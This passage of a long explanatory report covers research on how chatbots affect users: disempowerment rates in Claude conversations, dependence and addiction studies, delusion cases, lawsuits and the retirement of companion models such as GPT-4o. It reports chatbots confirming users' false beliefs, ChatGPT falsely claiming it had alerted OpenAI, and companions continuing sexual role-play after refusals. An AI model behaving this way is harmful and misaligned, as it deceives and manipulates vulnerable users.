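About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. An app that people used mainly to talk about their lives could have much higher rates, even with the same model.

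The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which the user submits to the AI as a superior, in 1 in 3,900. As these factors became more severe, disempowerment potential generally became more common. Some of that link may be an artefact, because the same model rated both from the same transcript and could have given high scores on everything to any conversation that seemed alarming overall.

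The most common way Claude distorted users' view of reality was by sycophantically validating false beliefs, which it seldom invented itself. The next most common was making unjustifiably precise claims about things nobody could know. People most often wanted to know what was going on in someone else's mind. In the severe cases, users described being watched or followed by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Each confirmation became evidence for a larger claim, and most of these conversations escalated.

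Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier. Users repeatedly asked Claude whether they were wrong or what they should say, and they seldom objected to the verdicts and scripts it gave them. Some of the romantic scripts included emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

Anthropic points out that these users were not passive victims, because they asked for the verdicts Claude gave them. The users did start these exchanges, but a person who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for an assessment, and "CONFIRMED" gives her no reasons to examine. That answer exploits her wish for reassurance, whether or not anyone intended it to, so it fits the definition of manipulation used here. Drafting a message for someone who wants one is harder to call manipulative, even if she regrets sending it. The design feature behind the verdicts is a tendency to agree without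 good reason, while the one behind the drafted messages is a readiness to write them without asking what the user wants to say.

### Ratings, regret and the rise during 2025

Claude's users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three forms.

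Conversations in which users seemed to have taken over Claude's values or acted on its words (actual value judgement or action distortion) got a well below average share of thumbs-up, while those with signs of actual reality distortion stayed above average. The result for action distortion is close to true by definition, since its main sign is that the user says she regrets what she did, and people who regret something rarely give it a thumbs-up. The result for reality distortion is more informative. A user who has adopted a false belief doesn't realize it is false, so she has nothing to complain about. If a company asked users for another rating a month later, it would catch the text messages they regretted sending but could miss the delusions entirely.

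Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May. The timing suggests that these models may have contributed, but the increase continued gradually over several months, and a new model should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it. People also had fewer simple failures to complain about as models improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated even if their number had not changed. A shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. The data are not enough to tell the other explanations apart.

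Since users' ratings favoured these conversations, the researchers tested whether a preference model's scores would too. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies chose among them. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering, so the model neither strongly favoured such replies, as users seemed to, nor strongly selected against them.

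In one prompt, a tired user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide" what to do next. One reply orders the user to stop and eat. The other gives the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. The preference model scored the order at 0.838 and the softer reply at −0.139. If these scores work like those in the Bradley–Terry formula, the order would be preferred about 73% of the time. Many people would agree with that choice, because being told to eat lunch takes away little autonomy. The example shows a weakness in the test, which can count a decisive answer as disempowering even when the person needs one. The researchers also found that their automatic grader sometimes classified nearly identical replies differently.

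### Conversations and people are different units

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. The roughly corresponding figure for Claude is 1 in 1,200 conversations with severe attachment, or about 0.08%. These figures don't show that ChatGPT's users are about twice as attached, because the first counts people and the second counts conversations.

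The share of users who show signs of attachment can be much higher or lower than the share of conversations that do. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, each has 20 conversations a week, and two of them are attached to it. If each of those two reveals the attachment in just one conversation, the signs appear in 0.2% of users and 0.01% of conversations. If the two instead have 100 conversations each and declare their love in all of them, the share of users is still 0.2%, but the share of conversations is about 1%. OpenAI estimated that signs of attachment appeared in 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages.

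The definitions also differ. In the Claude study, severe attachment meant something like "I don't know who I am without you", while OpenAI's category of heightened attachment to ChatGPT included milder cases. The products also attract different people. Each company measured its own product with its own classifier on conversations that outsiders cannot see, so nobody has been able to apply one definition to both.

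### Dependence in users' own words

To learn what it is like to be unable to stop using a chatbot, which chat logs don't show, researchers have turned to what users write to each other. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and the researchers paraphrased every quotation so that readers could not trace it.

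Many of these teenagers said chatbots had helped them. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and worked out something about their gender. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. These teenagers valued being able to talk without making an appointment or asking an adult's permission.

Others described feeling obligated to a chatbot they already knew was not real, so reminding them that it was a machine would have told them nothing new. One user's chatbot acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. Another user felt guilty about liking someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A third had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and a fourth kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. The guilt seems to come from designing chatbots to act as if they have needs. Some users also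 reported that chatbots continued sexual role-play after they had refused or said they were minors.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. In 125 entries, the largest group, the writers were absorbed in role-play and invented worlds. In another 86 they were attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot as dominating the writer's thoughts, 32% said it interfered with work or school, and 23% reported failed attempts to cut down. Shen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' addictive appeal to users getting exactly what they want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

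The size of the role-play group is surprising because concern about dependence usually focuses on companionship. For these users, the important features are customisation and the freedom to start any number of new stories, so making a chatbot less affectionate would probably help them little. Critics still dispute the word "addiction" because they doubt there is enough evidence of serious harm to people's daily lives. The posts provide some of that evidence, but only for people who already thought they had a problem.

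One user in this study described a Character.AI warning as "weirdly manipulative". It told anyone who tried to delete their account that they would lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. The user suspected that the company wanted young people to change their minds at the last moment. The warning was part of the company's account-deletion screen, so it was not a behaviour that a model had picked up in training.

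Simply trying to stop or cut down, for example by deleting the app, helped 13 people and did not help 15. One person kept deleting a ChatGPT account and coming back. Replacing the chatbot with something else worked better, as 18 of 19 entries about hobbies or other creative outlets, such as writing the stories oneself, called them helpful. Spending more time with people helped all four users with a chatbot friend or partner who mentioned it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, and people who have succeeded may be keener to post advice, but they suggest that what helps depends on what the chatbot was replacing.

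Relapse also comes up often elsewhere. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. They counted 176 posts mainly about dependence and 153 mainly about relapse, recovery and support. One person, isolated and dependent on a chatbot for about a year, said one of its replies was so upsetting that it became a reason to leave.

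### Ordinary users of companion apps

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated to researchers. This source is less selective than an addiction forum, where people post because something has gone wrong. The lead authors removed transcripts that were purely role-play, and up to five people coded each of the remaining 114.

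The researchers found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63% of the transcripts. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is what the apps are for. The coders counted one person for asking a character about its life as a spy. Emotional dependence, which they defined as seeking comfort or emotional support from the AI itself, appeared in 16 transcripts, or 14%. Only five contained a statement that the user did not need to talk to other people, and only one showed a user returning compulsively. Of all the messages that the coders marked, 61% came from just five transcripts.

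The coders found harm they could link to the chatbot in 12 transcripts. Much of this harm was disappointment. A man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked his name. He demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Another user told her companion that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back. A third said that talking to an AI made her sad because it felt as if she had nobody else. In such moments, users stop seeing the chatbot as empathetic and become more aware of what they lack. Presenting an app as a partner invites this disappointment because it raises expectations that a forgetful or generic reply fails to meet.

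The donors may still differ from other users. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share any data, and those with the most embarrassing or distressing chats had the most reason to refuse. Many of the histories were also short, with a median of 47 messages, counting both sides.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly to keep diaries for two weeks, then interviewed them. All of them valued the convenience. Their trust grew as the chatbot became familiar with them and because they felt they controlled the conversation. But the chatbots' steadily positive and personal language seemed to make it harder for participants to remember that they were talking to machines trained to talk that way. The study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so its participants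 were more likely to be people for whom using chatbots this way was working. The addiction forums have the opposite bias, and the typical user probably lies somewhere between the two groups.

### Delusions

Some people have developed false and sometimes dangerous beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", but it is not a recognised diagnosis, and some of these people may never have had a psychotic illness.

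In about 50 of the conversations in the Claude logs, users seemed to have adopted such beliefs, for instance that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships, sent accusing messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended.

Clinical reports include medical history that chat logs lack. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief and telling her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication and gone back to long chatbot sessions. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants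 before the first episode, and had restarted the stimulants before the second. Sleep loss and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis without a chatbot, which weakens the case as evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

A chat log can at least show what the chatbot contributed. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing form of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later used automatic classifiers on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it had alerted OpenAI. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the April update that had made ChatGPT more flattering, so that update alone cannot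 explain the case.

Brooks began to doubt the discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. His conversation with Gemini was new, while the first chatbot had been agreeing with him for three weeks. A language model continues the text it is given, which in a very long conversation includes all of its own earlier agreement. This may be why so many of the reality distortion conversations with Claude escalated. It also suggests that developers should test models deep into long conversations, since a test of one alarming message could miss the problem.

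Models have also failed such short tests. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 Stanford study in which chatbots often responded inappropriately to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill, because any product with so many users will have many who are unwell for other reasons.

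### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a death. Their cases have produced allegations, a preliminary ruling and settlements, which news reports sometimes fail to distinguish.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from other activities and experienced it as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and allowed the family to argue that the app was a product with a defective design. For that ruling, the judge had to assume that the mother's factual claims were true and did not decide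 whether they were.

In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and others that families had brought in several states. No jury therefore decided whether the design had contributed to the death, and the public learned less about what the company knew than a trial would have revealed. The settlement does not establish who was right, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and painful whatever the result.

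The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and failed to act on clear warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still say harmful things.

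Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned deaths, including that of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The other three came from people, including Brooks, who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown. Many of the plaintiffs blame the chatbots' constant agreement, humanlike warmth and a design that favours long conversations. Other research gives reasons to worry about each of these features but does not show that they caused a particular death.

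Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy, like a settlement, is not a finding of fault. US law ordinarily pauses private lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and people with claims against it must compete with its other creditors. State attorneys general objected to a sale of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said the service would keep running and user data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

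### Why cases cannot supply a rate or settle the cause

To sue, a family needs the chat logs, a lawyer and the strength to go to court. Most harms will never lead to a lawsuit, so the number of lawsuits is not an upper limit on the number of harms.

The cases do not give a lower limit either, because some of these tragedies might have happened anyway. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt, so families would find those conversations afterwards. Chatbots could also have prevented deaths, which would not appear in court records.

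To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare heavy users with people who did not use chatbots but were otherwise similar, including in their prior health. Even this comparison could mislead, because people may use chatbots more as they become ill. The month-long trials avoided this problem but were far too small to detect such rare outcomes.

A transcript can still show whether a reply was acceptable given what the user had written. If someone describes a plan to end his life and the chatbot discourages him from telling his parents, the reply is wrong whether or not it changes what happens next. Developers can find and fix such replies without waiting for proof of what caused a death.

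## What happened when companies changed or withdrew a chatbot people relied on

A chatbot's effects on people are hard to isolate because people choose how much to use it. But when a company changes a chatbot overnight, it affects all its users on the same date, whatever else is happening to them. Researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, studying it almost as if they had arranged it themselves. The change can also reveal attachment that is hard to see in ordinary use. Someone who opens an app every evening may love it or may just be in the habit, and she might not know which until the company takes it away.

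### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content on the app. Replika then removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide and without warning. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the update. Posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and the share that an automatic classifier judged negative rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar shift at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

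Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled sad. They found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. The posts don't measure how many of Replika's users felt this way. Since the number of posts quadrupled, some of the increase in negativity probably came from upset people who had seldom posted before.

The researchers also surveyed Replika users about what the companion meant to them. A group of 101 people from the Reddit forums felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close relative. Another 120, who imagined losing various things for ever, expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Only a pet scored higher for mourning, at 75 out of 100 compared with 64 for Replika. People who answer surveys on a fan forum are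 probably more attached than most users. Still, the gap between disappointment and mourning suggests that an ordinary customer satisfaction survey would miss much of what these users could lose.

### Whether it is still the same companion

De Freitas and colleagues think users mourned because the companion no longer seemed to be the one they knew, which the researchers call identity discontinuity. To test this, they ran two experiments where they asked users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn the original companion.

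| Experiment | Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 people) | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| First | The companion turns cold | 51 |
| First | The companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| Second (302 people) | No change | 14 |
| Second | The companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | The companion can love hundreds of users at once | 40 |

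People agreed that the last of these updates made the app more capable, but they still mourned. A developer who judges an update only by what the model can do could easily overlook this reaction.

On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the change, Replika let users who had joined before February restore their original companions. The experiment's option to go back was modeled on this. It reduced mourning but left it far higher than if nothing had changed.

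The evidence that a changed identity causes the mourning is weaker than the evidence that a cold companion does. People answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, so we can't tell which came first. People who felt that the companion's identity had changed also valued the app less, which fits the demands for refunds. All of them were imagining the update, though, and people often misjudge how they will feel. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, reports that in a survey of real users soon after Replika's change, those who thought their companion's identity had changed felt more mourning and had worse mental health.

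### Soulmate shuts down

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down after giving users about a week's notice, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Jaime Banks, who studies human relationships with machines at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, Scientific American reports. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered her open-ended questions.

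Most users in Banks's study described the loss as a death, some literally and others metaphorically. They knew the chatbot was not a person, but as Banks summarised their view, "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

A few people were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Banks worries that the others may grieve without support, because friends who would comfort someone after a death may not take the loss of a chatbot seriously.

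Many users spent the week's notice dealing with the approaching end together with their companions, and most tried to save their companion's personality and recreate it on another app. The study had only 58 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show whether this made the loss easier.

### GPT-4o, removed twice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

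Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their workflows was a mistake, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*. He had also warned against relying on AI for psychological support.

Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could therefore lose it when they were upset.

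On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models had better personalities and more creative ability, and that users could adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the models most people used. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits over GPT-4o or the April 2025 update that had caused the model to flatter its users.

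The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because only paying customers had been able to use it since August. The number of people it represents is also uncertain. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates about 100,000, assuming that ChatGPT has 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, the number would be about 800,000.

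### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language X posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as creative work. Each figure includes the 6% that did both. Attachment came up about twice as often as practical dependence, although Altman's apology had mentioned workflows.

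Some users felt that their companion could not exist on a different model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Lai suggests this is why few people talked about moving to another service, whereas Soulmate's users had. Some did try later. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before 4o was retired in February, users were building their own versions through OpenAI's developer interface.

Lai also looked at why private grief became a public campaign. Among posts that explicitly said OpenAI had taken away users' choice, 31% also included demands about rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The link with rights came almost entirely from 31 posts containing words like "forced" or "imposed", about half of which also mentioned rights. This is a small number, and someone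 who writes in political language is likely to use words about both force and rights. The result fits the idea that people resist a change more when someone imposes it on them, but it can't show that keeping the old model as an option would have prevented the protest.

The 27% is a share of 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. People who use a hashtag to save a model are also likely to care about it.

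*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed social media posts from the first 48 hours after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Attachment to GPT-4o appeared in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted OpenAI or criticised how it makes decisions. Naito attributes the gap to Japanese culture placing more weight on relationships. The posts can't establish this, because the two groups may be equally attached but express it differently in public. Naito also coded the posts with help from GPT-5, the model people were protesting against, and put ambiguous posts in whichever category was more emotional.

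Wu followed the movement for much longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classifying them with a language model, GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, some of which gave two, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. But only 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

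Posting peaked around the retirement in February, when users had two weeks' notice and could adjust the newer models' tone. This doesn't mean notice made things worse, because the movement had already existed for six months and the announcement gave it a deadline.

A tone setting may also fail to replace what people missed. Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that people recognise a companion partly by the history they share with it and its role in their lives, and may give these more weight than other features. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why a warmer GPT-5 could still seem like a different companion.

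### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages for each conversation. Three OpenAI models each went through every script five times, and an AI judge scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

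| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could have been due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but gave riskier advice, for instance to a user with panic attacks. The most serious failure was not visible in the averages. It occurred in a script where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

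Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because it was less consistent. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and users may remember the few exceptionally good replies and forget the rest. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following, which Keeman and Keeman attribute to few people using it for conversation. Selective memory could explain the attachment to GPT-4o, but the experiment didn't test what anyone remembered.

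This does not prove that users were wrong. No people rated the replies. The judge was part of EmpathyC, a product that the first author's company sells and that nobody has yet validated against human experts. All three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, so any difference between them would be hard to detect. The test included GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, but the paying users who protested in 2026 were being moved to GPT-5.2. The GPT-4o in the test may also have differed from the one people knew, because OpenAI offered developers ChatGPT's version under a separate name.

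The judge also scored how well a reply recognised and validated the feelings in a script, which is different from what users were describing. Perceived empathy can depend on in-jokes, memories and a familiar manner, which a scripted stranger doesn't have. Some of the change was deliberate, since OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A better test would have GPT-4o's former users talk to both models without knowing which was which.

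### Which changes upset people most

The Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o cases are famous because people protested or grieved in public. A wider search by Do and colleagues found 30 occasions, across 19 platforms, when a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of these changes, and business problems or strategy for 11.

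For 19 of the changes, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used automatic classifiers to detect signs of distress, and forums on other subjects to help account for events that affected everyone. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before, about 1.1% would afterwards. The evidence for the increase in suicidal feelings is weaker, because its margin of error runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

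The harm to users depended more on what the company took away than on whether the app kept running. Changes that removed or restricted something users needed for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% compared with other changes. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. The best estimate of this difference is 49%, with a plausible range of 7% to 108%.

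Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. That could be because the analysis used a single date for each change, so any distress people felt when they heard the news would have been counted as occurring before the change. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning did reduce feelings of loss when a chatbot conversation ended, especially among people who were more attached.

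The 30 changes are not typical of software updates, because the researchers included a change only if users had lost access altogether or there was evidence that they had reacted badly to it. The results are therefore better for comparing upsetting changes than for estimating how often updates cause distress. They also describe what people wrote, and the classifiers can't distinguish literal posts about wanting to die from figurative ones.

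### Preserving the chatbot or discouraging the attachment

Lai concludes that companies should protect what users rely on, for example by keeping archives, offering access to old models or letting people carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. A companion app presents its chatbot as a lasting partner, but the company can change or delete that partner whenever it likes. On this view, a company that has encouraged users' attachment shouldn't treat ending it as a routine software update.

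The opposite view is that attachment is itself the harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to discontinuation and the lack of a natural end to the relationship as harmful traits. If attachment is the harm, the grief over GPT-4o shows that OpenAI should have made it harder to get attached to, and keeping it available would only have given more people time to become dependent.

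Users' grief doesn't show which of these views is right, because people mourn bad partners as well as good ones, and people who give up a drug also suffer. It would help to know whether users were better off a year after losing the chatbot, but none of these studies followed them for that long. In an earlier trial, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but most of them had used it mainly for practical tasks. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on losing AI companions, says the evidence does not establish that emotional dependency on them is a clinical disorder.

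A company can often act on both views by making its next chatbot less clingy and giving existing users time to leave the old one. This is harder when the old model is unsafe. If GPT-4o does miss signs of self-harm that newer models catch, keeping it available for those who love it would put some of them in danger. Removing it overnight would also hurt them, so an early announcement and a fixed end date seem better than either. Naito points out that delay has a drawback too, because the more people become attached to a model, the harder it is for a company to correct or replace it.

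### How companies now retire chatbots

OpenAI's practice has changed the most visibly. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o with almost no warning. In 2026 it gave 15 days' notice, explained its reasons and promised to be clear about future changes, but it did not let individual customers keep using the model in ChatGPT. On 17 February it also withdrew the developers' version that had matched the one in ChatGPT, so the GPT-4o that most people remembered was gone. According to Wu, developers could still use an older version from November 2024.

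Other companies have offered different kinds of help. When Inflection shifted its focus to business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. The makers of Moxie, a companion robot for children, ran out of money but released software called OpenMoxie to keep the robot's basic functions working. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s about a month before it took effect, and began by limiting them to two hours a day.

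Such measures are still the exception. Do and colleagues judged that companies had given adequate notice for 10 of the 30 changes and practical help for 8. Some of the other changes made it harder for users to maintain a relationship with their chatbot. For example, Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their chats.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (February 2026) reported that no platform had deliberately designed how a relationship with its chatbot should end. Its proposals, as summarised on OpenAI's forum in *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, include gradual "sunset modes", readable copies of conversations and a clear statement of whether a change is permanent. The paper also recommends that a companion acknowledge the user's feelings and guide them towards other activities and people. A company could test that recommendation by randomly giving some users a guided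 farewell and others only an announcement, then asking both groups how they were a few months later.

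## Experiments on distrust of algorithmic advice and decisions

People can also lose faith in an unchanged system just because they see it make a mistake. Psychologists have studied this mainly with statistical forecasting models, because they can check afterwards whether the model or the person was right.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about several real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile for success among their classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to make its own predictions. The researchers described the model to participants as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

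Researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each, another watched a model make 15, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer.

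Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened in three more experiments. In one, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own. In the other two, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

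Across the studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even among these people, reluctance to choose the model was statistically significant in three of the four experiments. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it every time, while seeing a person make larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person only once.

People had also expected far too much of the model. In the largest experiment, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15. This is disillusionment in the sense used here, and it made their expectations more accurate. But they also became less willing to bet on the model, which was a mistake because they still expected it to get many more states exactly right than they would themselves (about 15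 against 9).

### Giving an algorithm more weight

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They used a measure called weight on advice. A person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses 100, an adviser says 140, and she settles on 120. She moved 20 of a possible 40, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. If she has one adviser who is about as accurate as she is, averaging the two guesses usually works best, which means a weight of 0.5. Most people give other people's advice a weight of only 0.3 to 0.35.

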